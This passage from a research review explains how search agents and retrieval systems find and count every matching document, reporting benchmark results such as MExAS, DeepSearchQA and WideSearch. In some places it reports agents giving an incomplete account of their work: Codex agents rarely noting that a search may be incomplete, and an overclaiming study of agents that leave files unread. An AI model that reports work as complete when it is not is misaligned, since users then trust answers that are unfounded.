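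A set contains every document that matches the pattern, so its count is exact in that sense, but the pattern may not capture what the user meant. In one recorded run, the agent had to find out where the rapper Meek Mill was detained. It searched the relevant pages for "detain" and then "arrest", found nothing, and succeeded with "prison" or "jail". The agent tried other words because its first searches came back empty. If a pattern finds most but not all of the right documents, the agent has much less reason to keep searching, because the set looks plausible. Its instructions also require a count to be a single integer, "not hedged with 'at least' or 'approximately'".

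Hasson and colleagues also tested much larger collections, where having a model fill in a table would be very expensive. They started with about 6,000 Wikipedia documents and added other Wikipedia articles until the collection reached five million. The table shows scores out of 100.

| System | 100,000 documents | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved sets with a light index | 80.5 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
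| A-RAG | 88.5 | 84.0 | 80.0 | did not finish |
| Standard RAG, top 100 chunks | 28.5 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 16.3 |

The light index for five million documents took under 20 minutes to build, while A-RAG's index wasn't ready after 48 hours. The agent took 13 to 16 seconds per question at every collection size. With only 100 questions, score differences of a few points mean little, but it is impressive that the results stayed steady as the collection grew.

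However, these results are for looking up facts. The 100 questions come from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions chain a few facts together, such as where the composer of a certain song was born. The results don't show that the agent can count correctly in a collection of a million documents, and its design makes large counts harder. In a big collection, a text search that would match more than 1,000 documents doesn't produce a set, so the agent has to narrow the search or find another route, such as a pattern that the system indexed in advance.

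### Finding a total or counting the members

Every system described so far has had to find the members of a set and count them. But someone may already have published the total, and then a system can answer a "how many" question from the one sentence that states it. Search engines have long relied on this.

Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022), in *Answering Count Queries with Explanatory Evidence*, used the question of how many songs John Lennon wrote to show how unreliable answers to count queries can be. Google's top result gave "more than 150" or "almost 200", depending on the wording. Wikidata listed 217 songs but had incomplete information on which of them Lennon wrote for the Beatles. The longer paper that followed, *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text*, describes a search result for Lennon's Beatles songs that highlighted the number 22, which was a count of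 George Harrison's songs.

Their system, CoQEx, combined both routes. It extracted a number from each of up to 50 search results, recorded the model's confidence in each number, and chose the median weighted by confidence. Suppose the results give 150, 160, 180, 180 and 210, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The most frequent number is 180 and the one with the highest confidence is 150, but the weighted median is 160. CoQEx then sorted the other numbers by what they seemed to count. For the languages of Indonesia, it would treat "about 750 dialects" as another estimate of the same total, "27 major regional languages" as a subgroup and "2000 ethnic groups" as something else.

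To find members, CoQEx changed "how many" to "which" in each question and collected the names in the answers. On 75 questions with hand-labelled examples, its first ten names included only 18% of the prominent members, while Google's direct answers included 3%.

The totals were better but still often wrong. In the longer paper, CoQEx answered 85% of the questions and came within 10% of the accepted number for 38% of those. Google gave a direct answer to only 18% of the questions and came within 10% for 93% of those, partly because many of the accepted numbers came from Google itself. These systems used language models that are very weak by today's standards, so the scores are only of historical interest. Relying on published totals is still a problem, though. The true number kept changing for half of the questions, such as those about how many employees a company has, so even an accurately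 quoted total could be out of date. A private folder of contracts may have no published total.

Showing members and sources alongside a count helps people catch errors. In a user study, Ghosh and colleagues asked people to judge whether counts were correct. When people saw only the number, they recognized 28% of the incorrect counts as wrong. This rose to 45% when they saw some of the members and 53% when they saw the source text.

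## Search agents on fully labelled document collections

AGGBench and GlobalQA mostly tested small models, and some of the answer keys in OBLIQ-Bench were incomplete. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in MExAS, which runs agents built on leading models of late 2026 on collections where every document has a label. The best agent found only 82% of the documents it should have found.

### The ten collections

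Zhang and colleagues adapted existing datasets from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking.

| Collection | Documents | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | 290,956 | Statements that the accompanying passage contradicts |
| CLERC | 60,139 | Court passages that cite one of four given cases, with the case's name and citation masked |
| CaseHOLD | 50,579 | Court passages that misstate what a cited case decided |
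| FEVEROUS | 50,505 | Claims that the accompanying Wikipedia evidence refutes |
| CUAD | 8,306 | Contract clauses in four categories, such as exclusivity |
| Evidence Inference | 8,162 | Trial comparisons in which the treatment significantly lowered the outcome |
| HoVer | 7,248 | Claims that the accompanying Wikipedia articles do not support |
| BioDEX | 7,108 | Medical papers that report one of five adverse drug reactions |
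| Codeforces and CodeNet | 6,109 | Programs that an online judge rejected |
| MedQA+ | 4,676 | Patient notes that contain a medical error |

The labels come from the original datasets. Lawyers sorted the contract clauses, doctors read the trial reports, and online judges ran the programs on hidden tests. In CaseHOLD and MedQA+, most of the errors are wrong multiple-choice options inserted in place of the right answer. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents qualify for each question, because Zhang and colleagues wanted qualifying documents to be rare, as they often are in real searches.

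An agent can judge each of these documents without looking at any other, so all ten tasks belong to the easier class in Singhal and colleagues' scheme, where the work grows only in proportion to the size of the collection.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both programs let a model work with files and a command line. Each run started in a folder with one file per document. The agents had no internet access and received a short instruction to answer the question and save the list. Each question required a list of every qualifying document, but the agents weren't told to read every file. For each task, Zhang and colleagues drew ten random samples, each containing half the collection, and ran each agent once per sample, for a total of 100 runs per agent.

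### Recall falls as the collection grows

The table shows average scores in percent. For the last column, the agents judged 100 documents per task, half of which qualified.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 on 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8 | 64.9 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 94.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the gap in F1 that finding the documents is much harder than judging them. The gap exaggerates the difference, because precision is higher on a balanced sample than in a collection where few documents qualify. On the 100 documents, Opus 5.5 wrongly accepted about 5% of those that didn't qualify. If it did the same in a collection where only 5% of the documents qualify, it would return about as many wrong documents as right ones. Even if it still found the same share of the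 qualifying documents, its precision would fall to about 49% and its F1 to about 64%, which is the F1 it scored when it had to search.

Recall is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many other documents there are. All three agents had about 93% recall on the 100 documents, but 63%, 70% and 82% on the half-size collections.

The Codex agents had much lower recall on larger collections. On a tenth of each collection, all three agents had similar recall. On the full collections, GPT-6.1 Sol's recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 84.3% to 53.1%, while Opus 5.5's fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%. Precision changed little. Recall stayed high for all three agents on CUAD and MedQA+, which have only 0.6 to 0.7 million tokens of text each.

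Recall varied widely from run to run. On half-size samples of NLI, Opus 5.5's recall ranged from 31% to 84%, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 32% to 89% on the programming task. Someone who runs an agent only once can't tell whether its recall was high or low.

### Rules written from a sample

The recorded runs explain most of the difference between the agents. The full NLI collection has 11,638 contradictions. In one run each, GPT-6.1 Sol found 17.7% of them and Opus 5.5 found 79.7%. (Their averages on the half-size samples were 20.3% and 75.4%, so these runs were fairly typical.)

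GPT-6.1 Sol searched with rules:

1. It printed 295 of the statement-passage pairs to see what they looked like.
2. It wrote a program with rules for signs of contradiction. One rule looked for a negation such as "never" in one text, with the negated words also appearing in the other. Other rules looked for clashing numbers or dates, or for someone who was asleep in one text and active in the other.
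3. It ran the program on all 290,956 pairs, printed some of the matches and tightened the rules. One match paired a passage about a place with friendly people and a statement that many places on Earth don't have friendly people, which is no contradiction.
4. It returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were correct.

The model received no text from 98.9% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this by checking whether any five-word sequence unique to a document appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Rules can still find documents that the model never reads, and they found about three quarters of the correct answers this way.

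But in step 3 the agent checks only what its rules matched, so it removes false matches and never reviews contradictions that the rules missed. For example, one statement calls Mauritania a "People's Republic" where the passage has "Islamic Republic". The rules miss this contradiction because it involves no negation and no clashing number or date.

On NLI, CLERC and CaseHOLD, between 84% and 98% of the answers that the Codex agents missed were in documents whose text they never saw. When the agents saw at least half of a qualifying document's distinctive text, they returned it 91% of the time. That figure probably overstates how reliably they recognise qualifying documents, because they mostly chose to look at documents that already seemed likely to qualify.

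The agents also read less in total when the collection was larger. GPT-6.1 Sol saw most of the text of 4,510 pairs when it had a quarter of the NLI collection, but did so for only 1,338 pairs when it had the whole collection. The Codex agents rarely mentioned in their final messages that the search might be incomplete.

Rules failed in a different way on FEVEROUS. GPT-6 Astra listed the words in each claim that were missing from its evidence and used these lists to pick claims for review. One false claim swapped the ratings that two reviewers gave, but both numbers were in the evidence, so the word check did not catch the error. The agent's program assigned a confidence of 0.9 to unreviewed claims whose words all appeared in the evidence. The agent missed 404 answers in that run, including 269 from which it had never seen any text.

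On the programming task, GPT-6.1 Sol ran the submissions on the example inputs in each problem, then focused on programs that failed or had suspicious features. Of the 305 programs that the online judges had rejected, 221 passed every example and failed only on hidden tests. The agent found 24 of those 221. This shortcut works unusually badly on this collection, though, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the rejected Codeforces programs that failed on the examples.

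### Dividing the collection among sub-agents

Claude Opus 5.5 delegated the reading to other models in 99 of its 100 runs, with a median of 56.5 sub-agents per run. On the full NLI collection, it split the pairs into 179 batches and gave each batch to a copy of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. The sub-agents had to read every pair themselves, without scripts, and label it "contradicted", "supported" or "neither", adding a question mark when they were unsure.

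Opus 5.5 then had to merge the labels. The table compares the two groups of possible contradictions with the dataset's labels.

| Sub-agents' label | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 11,727 | 67.5% |
| Contradicted, but unsure | 5,161 | 26.4% |

Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of the 5,161 unsure pairs, judged about 23 to be real contradictions, and put all 5,161 in its answer. This added about 1,360 correct pairs and 3,800 wrong ones. Recall rose from 68.0% to 79.7%, but precision fell from 67.5% to 54.9%, and F1 fell by about three points.

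If the dataset's labels are right, a random sample of 30 unsure pairs should contain about eight contradictions. Opus 5.5 counted 23, so bad luck in sampling can't explain this decision. Either Opus 5.5 used a looser definition of contradiction than the dataset, or many of the dataset's labels are wrong. The unsure pairs made up less than 2% of the collection, so it could have sent them to a stronger model for a second reading.

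A sub-agent had seen almost all the answers that Opus 5.5 missed on NLI. Of the 2,359 missed contradictions, the sub-agents had labelled 1,743 "neither" and 616 "supported". In one of them, the passage describes a photographer taking pictures of a building covered in vines, and the statement is that the photographer's arms are full of groceries. The sub-agent chose "neither", which is defensible.

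A second reading doesn't help much if the same model repeats its mistakes, so agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right. In one MedQA+ run, Opus 5.5 told its sub-agents that perhaps half of the 2,338 patient notes contained an error, when only 90 did. It later shuffled the notes and gave them to new sub-agents, this time saying that the error rate was unknown. The final list had 87 of the 90 errors and 85 false alarms, 71 of which had been flagged in both rounds.

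Reading every program did help on the programming task. Opus 5.5 found 214 of the 221 rejected programs that passed the examples. One of these programs calculated how many taxis some groups of children needed by dividing the total number of children by four, although each group had to stay together. A sub-agent tried groups of 3, 3 and 2, which need three taxis, but the program's method gives two. Reading every program again reduced precision, because the judges had accepted 207 of the 501 programs on the final list.

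On CLERC, BioDEX and Evidence Inference, Opus 5.5 used keywords to choose which documents or excerpts its sub-agents would see. In one BioDEX run, the sub-agents received at most seven matching sentences from each paper for each reaction. One paper on COVID-19 had 18 sentences about low platelet counts, and the excerpt left out a passage that mentioned an antibiotic as a possible cause. The sub-agent scored the paper 0.15, below the cutoff of 0.4, and Opus 5.5 left it out. In that run, 196 of the 232 missed answers had passed the keyword filter and then scored below the cutoff. Opus 5.5's average recall on BioDEX was 78%, only slightly above the Codex agents' 75% and 76%.

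A search agent can read most of a collection and still miss most of the answers. On half-size samples of CaseHOLD, Opus 5.5 and its sub-agents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents but found 34% of the answers. GPT-6 Astra found the same share of answers after seeing most of the text of 3% of the documents. Opus 5.5 had found 80% of the answers when it judged 100 CaseHOLD documents. Part of the drop may come from the sub-agents, which Zhang and colleagues restricted to Haiku 5.5 to save money.

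### A cheap model that reads everything

Zhang and colleagues compared the agents with a simple baseline. A program feeds every document in the collection to GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, in batches of up to 20 documents and 60,000 tokens, and prompts it to identify the ones that qualify. The table gives the cost of doing all ten tasks once on half-size collections. "Tokens used" is the amount of new input and output divided by the size of the collections.

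| System | Cost | Tokens used | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna reads everything | $29 | 1.61× | 80.8 | 43.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $36 | 0.06× | 62.8 | 64.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $173 | 0.08× | 69.6 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $317 | 2.56× | 81.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 |

The baseline had almost the same recall as Opus 5.5 for about a tenth of the price. It was also slightly cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol read far less of the text. Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, while agents cost more per token and resubmit their earlier steps as they work. GPT-6.1 Sol resubmitted 129 million tokens this way over the ten tasks.

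The baseline had low precision. On average, more than half of the documents it returned were wrong according to the datasets' labels, and its F1 was lower than every agent's. It also ran only once per task, so its scores are less certain than averages over ten runs. Luna nearly tied with Opus 5.5 overall, but its recall was 17 points lower on the programming task and 22 points higher on CaseHOLD.

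Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger agent check the baseline's output, though they didn't test this. On NLI, the baseline's scores imply that it returned about 10,000 of 145,478 pairs, so the stronger agent would have to read only about 7% of the collection. The agent could remove false entries but not recover the one-fifth of correct answers that Luna had rejected.

Database researchers have methods that could recover some of these missed documents. In *Falcon*, Liu, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe an approach to what they call semantic filtering, in which a cheap model classifies the documents it is confident about and passes the rest to a strong model. The strong model then checks doubtful documents that the cheap one would have rejected. An earlier method of this type, SUPG, can guarantee a level of precision or recall with a fixed budget for the strong model, according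 to *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026). The main remaining risk is that the cheap model makes confident mistakes, because the strong model never gets those documents.

### Errors in the answer keys

Many of the answers counted as wrong in MExAS may be right. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol read 1,000 documents that agents had returned but the datasets counted as wrong. It attributed 58.5% of the cases to errors in the datasets' labels. For example, the claim that neither *Pachystegia* nor *Passiflora* belongs to the family Passifloraceae is labelled as supported in HoVer, although the accompanying article places *Passiflora* in that family.

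If these verdicts are correct, applying them task by task would raise average precision from 61% to about 84% for Opus 5.5, and from 65% to about 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. There are two reasons to be cautious about the verdicts. GPT-6.2 Sol agreed with the two OpenAI agents more often (61% and 63% of the time) than with Opus 5.5 (52%), possibly because related models make similar judgements. It also judged the label wrong in 80% of cases on the programming task, but that task is to find the programs that the online judge rejected, so a program with a real bug that the judge's tests missed is not a correct answer.

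Labelling errors also affect recall, which is exact only relative to the answer key. According to the key, the agents wrongly returned about 12% of HoVer's documents on average, but GPT-6.2 Sol judged the label wrong for 95% of the ones it checked. The key contains only 4% of the documents. By those judgments, it omits more than twice as many unsupported claims as it includes, so the share of the true total that the agents found is unknown. The fall in recall on larger collections is more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues used the same labels at every size.

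### Other tests of agents with files

Agents can leave documents unread even when the whole set fits in their context window. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review file sets of this size. The tasks included checking a billing service for security problems and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a file counted as touched if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it.

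The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. The Codex agents in MExAS had a similar problem: most of the answers they missed on the largest collections were in text the model never read.

The same study suggests that the two strategies in MExAS depend partly on instructions. Codex can also start sub-agents. When Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use sub-agents, both families more often touched every file than when sub-agents were forbidden. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might therefore have read much more of the MExAS collections if the prompt had told them to divide up the work. MExAS tested only three agents in two programs, so it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the software around it.

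*CorpusQA* (2026) also compares searching the text with working through it, using Gemini 2.5 Pro in both systems. With 128,000 tokens of documents, an agent that keeps notes in a memory scored 68 and standard RAG scored 56. With a million tokens, the agent's score fell to 45 and RAG's to 17.

*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for coding agents. Codex with GPT-5 beat the best published results on four of five benchmarks. It correctly answered 88.5% of questions about a collection of 100,000 web documents, compared with 65% for standard RAG. Adding an embedding search tool lowered its score to 84%, perhaps because the agent then ran fewer file searches of its own.

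These results are compatible with MExAS because most of the questions need only one answer. In one example, Codex was asked which user had the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences. It wrote rules for words such as "no", "not" and "never" and for mismatched quantities, much as GPT-6.1 Sol did on NLI. Cao and colleagues present this as a successful strategy. Such rules can miss most of the contradictions and still identify the right user, as long as they miss a similar share for each user. If the question had asked for a full list of contradictions, each one the rules missed would have counted as an error.

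In another of their examples, the task is to find the last spell that a character cast in each episode of a long transcript. Codex's first script missed many spells, so the agent looked at the intermediate results, found new spell names, and improved the script. An episode with no spell beside it shows that something may be missing, but a list of contradictions has no such blanks because nobody knows in advance how many entries it should have.

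## Agents that compile lists from the open web

Every document in MExAS is labeled, but nobody has such labels for the web. Early benchmarks avoided this problem by using fixed copies of Wikipedia. In QAMPARI, the answers to one question are spread across many paragraphs, and in QUEST, queries combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". In newer benchmarks, agents search the live web, where nobody, including the people who write the answer keys, can read every page.

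### Almost right and fully right

DeepSearchQA, which Gupta and colleagues published in January 2026, has 900 questions from 17 fields. Some questions have a single answer and others have a set of answers. Each question refers to a fixed date or an unchanging source, such as the 2020 census, so that its answer stays the same. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the recorded answer. If their results differed from the recorded answer, the researchers corrected it, identified the reviewer's mistake or discarded the question as ambiguous.

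A language model compares each response with the key and sorts it into one of four classes:

- Fully correct responses match the key exactly.
- Correct responses with extraneous answers contain every right item and at least one wrong one.
- Partially correct responses contain some of the right items but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- Fully incorrect responses contain no right item.

The table shows results for the best four systems at the time, in percent. The partially correct share is 100 minus the sum of the other three classes.

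| System | Fully correct | Extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 |

Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent for long web investigations, had an F1 of 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its responses were fully correct. The gap comes from the 24% of responses that were neither fully correct nor fully wrong, which had an average F1 of about 66%. The two measures can also rank systems differently. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher F1 than GPT-5 but fewer fully correct responses, so GPT-5 would have been the better choice for someone who needs complete lists.

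### Three ways to get a list wrong

An agent that stops early misses the obscure items. For example, an agent answering the earlier question about countries with between one and two million people might check Estonia and Latvia but never consider Bahrain.

Other agents include items that don't belong on the list, either to hedge or because they don't apply every condition. One DeepSearchQA task is to list the botanists who have papers in a section of the Sherardian Library but were never Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but failed to filter it correctly.

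An unreadable file can also end a search. Another question was which major US airports moved up the on-time arrival rankings between 2023 and 2024 while staying within a certain range of punctuality. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to contain all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. Gemini Deep Research found the same data, then searched other sources and got part of the answer. This failure is probably the easiest to fix, because an agent that can run code can read a spreadsheet.

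### What eight attempts show

Gupta and colleagues also report that the share of questions Gemini Deep Research answered fully correctly rose from 67% with one attempt per question to 75% with two, 82% with four and 86% with eight. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Google's announcement of the agent, describe the comparison as pass@1 against pass@8 on 200 of the questions. Under the usual definition of pass@8, a question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts matches the answer key. A user with eight different lists and no key would still have to work out which one is complete.

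The agent also tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. If every attempt had an independent 67% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would be right 89% of the time, and at least one of eight almost always. But on about 14% of the questions, all eight attempts failed. Either the agent couldn't answer these questions or their answer keys were wrong.

### How far models have overtaken DeepSearchQA

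Models have nearly solved the benchmark, as measured by F1. All Things How, a technology site, lists F1 scores of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Opus 4.7. Moonshot reported 95.0% for its Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. He doesn't name the measure, but it is probably also F1.

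These scores don't show how many lists are complete. For the four systems in the table above, the share of responses that weren't fully correct was 1.5 to 1.9 times the gap between F1 and 100%. At that ratio, an F1 of 95% would mean that roughly nine responses in ten are fully correct. But the ratio depends on the kind of error. If every imperfect response lacked one item out of five, an F1 of 95% would mean that 45% of responses are incomplete.

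### Filling in whole tables

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, gave agents the more laborious task of filling in a table from the live web. The test has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. In one, the agent must list every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue, which takes 533 rows. The average table has about 1,470 cells, and an agent succeeds only if every cell is right and there are no missing or extra rows.

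In 2025, the best system, a team of agents that all used OpenAI's o3 model, succeeded on 5.1% of the questions. Ten people each worked alone on two questions, with any tools they liked and no time limit. They completed four of the 20 tables correctly (20%). On individual cells, their F1 was 82%, compared with 57% for the o3 team.

If mistakes were independent, an agent could get only about one cell in 2,100 wrong and still complete a 1,470-cell table without a mistake half the time. The agents' recall was much lower than their precision, so they missed more than they made up. Wong and colleagues found that agents often failed to break a question into searches that covered all of it. When a search returned nothing useful, many stopped searching and answered from what they had already found or from memory.

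Repeated attempts had the same limitation as on DeepSearchQA. Wong and colleagues ran another model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times on each question. Its best attempts at each table reached a cell F1 close to 80%, but on more than 80% of the questions, none of the 128 attempts produced a perfect table. In *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a follow-up that combines collecting large amounts of information with multi-step reasoning, agents succeeded on an average of 2.39% of the questions.

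Models have improved since then. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 randomly chosen WideSearch questions using GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheaper line of models. Agents that searched the web and read pages as plain text averaged an F1 of 65.8% for cells, compared with the 2025 paper's highest average of 62.2%, from a team of agents using Claude Sonnet 4. Letting an agent also operate web pages through a browser barely changed its score, at 66.0%, but nearly quadrupled the cost. This comparison measured only cells, and leading models from late 2026 would probably score higher.

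### The right names with the wrong details

*Ko-WideSearch*, from June 2026, tested stronger models on 228 smaller Korean tables. One task is to list every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and current fleet size. The right answer has nine rows. Finding the airlines is fairly easy, but an airline's fleet size is usually on a different page from its name.

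The table shows scores in percent. *Ko-WideSearch* uses Item-F1 to measure whether the agent listed the right members, while WideSearch uses the term for individual cells.

| What has to be right | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the set (Item-F1) | 92.8 | 94.6 | 80.4 |
| Details of the members found (Column-F1) | 74.3 | 75.6 | 63.9 |
| Full rows (Row-F1) | 53.7 | 51.6 | 45.0 |
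| The whole table | 19.3 | 15.8 | 12.3 |

GPT-5.5 found most of the members, but it got only about half the rows and fewer than one in five tables entirely right. That is a larger share of tables than any system got entirely right on WideSearch in 2025, but the tables in this test average only about 64 cells, not counting the names.

Strict marking explains little of the gap between systems' scores for list members and their scores for full rows. When a language model re-marked nine systems and accepted different wordings of the same place, name or description, their full-row scores rose by only 0.8 to 4.9 points. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values.

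Wrong fleet sizes might not matter to someone who wants only a list of airlines, but they matter when the question is how many low-cost airlines operate more than 20 aircraft. To answer it, the agent has to find every low-cost airline and look up its fleet size. A wrong number can remove an airline that qualifies or add one that doesn't, making both the list and the count wrong.

A high membership score doesn't mean that the list of names is complete. *Ko-WideSearch* sorts responses by the first stage at which they fail, and counts membership as essentially correct if its F1 is at least 90%. An agent could leave out three of 20 members and still pass, as long as it added no wrong ones. Opus 4.7 failed on membership in 18% of the questions, passed but got a detail wrong in another 66%, and made no errors in the remaining 16%.

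Agents did no worse on longer lists in this test, with an average score for full rows of 35% both on tables with 8 to 15 rows and on those with more than 30. Many of the longest lists cover sports seasons, where an agent can go through the teams and years in order. Tables were harder when they had more columns, or when their rows combined two things, such as 17 provinces in each of two elections. GPT-5.5 also did better when one page contained the whole table, scoring 75% for full rows compared with 51% when it had to combine pages, although all the single-page tables came from the easiest group.

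### Searching more and searching differently

Models that searched more did not produce better tables. Qwen3.6-35B used its search tools 66 times per table, more than any other model, but scored only 16% on full rows. GPT-5.5 scored 54% with 33 uses, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% with 26. However, weak models may search a lot because they are making little progress, so this comparison across models doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would gain nothing from searching more.

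Drug companies and investors have a practical reason to care about this. They search for experimental drugs to buy or license, and many of these first appear in local news or registries outside the English-speaking world. In a study of this kind of search, Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Globally*, compared their company's Bioptic Agent with general-purpose systems. It repeats the following steps:

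1. Copies of a language model search in English and Chinese, following a particular line of investigation.
2. A second model checks every drug they find against the conditions in the question.
3. A third merges drugs that appear under several names, such as a development code and a brand name.
4. A fourth reviews the previous searches and mistakes and proposes three narrower lines of investigation that don't overlap. For hepatitis B drugs, for example, one line covers a certain type of drug in Japan and Taiwan.
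5. The system decides which line to follow next.

To make that decision, the system first gives each completed search a reward

r = p · n

where p is the share of the drugs found that passed the check and n is the number of valid drugs that were new. It then gives each line of investigation the priority

W/N + 1.2 · √(log M / N)

Here W is the total reward from that line and its branches, N is the number of times the system has tried them, and M is the number of tries for the broader line above it. The first term favours lines that have produced many new drugs. The second favours lines the system has rarely tried, so it doesn't keep returning to the same productive sources.

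Nobody knows the full answer set for such questions, so Vinogradov and colleagues measured recall by checking whether an agent's list contained one drug already known to be a right answer. They took these drugs from regional news in local languages, kept those with little coverage in English, and wrote a question to match each one. The final test had 22 questions. A language model with web access judged the precision of the whole list.

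| System | Known drugs found, of 22 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent, using GPT-5.2 | 16 | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 14 | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 12 | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 8 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 68.3% |

The Bioptic Agent found only two more known drugs than the next-best system, which is weak evidence that its recall is higher. Its lead in precision is larger, but it filters its own lists with a checker much like the one that grades them. The agent's developers also designed the test, which consists mostly of drugs with little English coverage, so searching in Chinese helps.

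The comparison with GPT-5.2 is more informative, because the Bioptic Agent uses the same model for its searches. One run of GPT-5.2 found four of the known drugs. Vinogradov and colleagues also repeatedly showed GPT-5.2 everything it had found and told it to find more. This helped at first but levelled off well below the Bioptic Agent, as the model kept returning to similar evidence. A version of the Bioptic Agent without separate languages or the branching plan also stopped improving earlier, even though it ran 50 rounds of searches and the full version ran only 20. The researchers removed both features at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that extra searches help if they look in new places.

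### How complete are the answer keys?

Checking whether a system finds one known drug per question doesn't require a complete answer key, as ordinary recall does. But it only measures recall of drugs chosen to be hard to find, so a system that found 16 of 22 probably found a larger share of all the qualifying drugs.

The other three tests rely on agreement. Gupta and colleagues compared independent reviewers' work with the original key. For WideSearch, several annotators searched, checked one another's work and revised the tables repeatedly. This was necessary because people working alone had a low success rate, so one person's key would usually have contained an error. In *Ko-WideSearch*, a second agent made its own list from the question alone, and the question stayed in the test only if the two lists agreed closely enough.

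Agreement between two lists is good evidence that the listed items are right, but weaker evidence that the list is complete. Two people who use the same search engine can both miss an item that it ranks low. Some responses in DeepSearchQA's "extraneous answers" class may therefore be more complete than the answer key. The overlap between two lists can help estimate how much both missed, but only if the searches are sufficiently independent.

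Requiring agreement also changes which questions end up in a test. If two careful searchers produce different lists, the question may be vague, or its answers may be hard to find. A benchmark that discards such questions loses some of the hardest cases along with the vague ones. Many DeepSearchQA questions also name the source to use, so the agent knows where the list ends. In *Ko-WideSearch*, 30 of the 45 hardest tables are about sports seasons, which have a known set of teams and fixtures. An investor looking for every drug of a certain type has no known set to check against. According to Vinogradov and colleagues, real questions of this sort can have hundreds or thousands of answers, far more than DeepSearchQA typically requires.

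Other choices made the tests harder. Wong and colleagues discarded questions that a person could answer in under ten minutes or from fewer than ten web pages, and those that a model could answer fully from memory. A score on one of these tests therefore can't be used to predict recall on an ordinary web question, but it is most likely to overestimate recall on questions without a clear boundary.

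### When the web changes

Even a complete key can go out of date. Airlines buy and sell aircraft, so *Ko-WideSearch* attaches a date to questions about things that change. The date fixes the right answer, but the agent still has to find a page that shows the old figure. Gupta and colleagues note that a website may disappear or change substantially after the key is written. An agency may also revise its figures for past years, and an agent that reads the current page correctly will then be marked wrong. Changes to the web can therefore account for part of the difference between two scores from different months.

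A test can also become easier over time, because people post its questions and answers online, where a search agent can find them. Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, after a better check caught more cases of this kind. In one set-up, it identified 11 affected questions, blocked the pages with the leaked answers and reran the questions. The model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Google published the DeepSearchQA questions and answers, whereas researchers have to request the *Ko-WideSearch* data.

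## Measuring and estimating what a search has missed

Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so searchers have to measure or estimate what they have missed. Lawyers and medical researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. A well-known study of a lawsuit showed that even experienced searchers can badly misjudge how much they have missed.

### A litigation search, checked by sampling

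Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied document searches for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers used STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing specified words, to search a database of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found enough, which meant more than 75% of the relevant documents.

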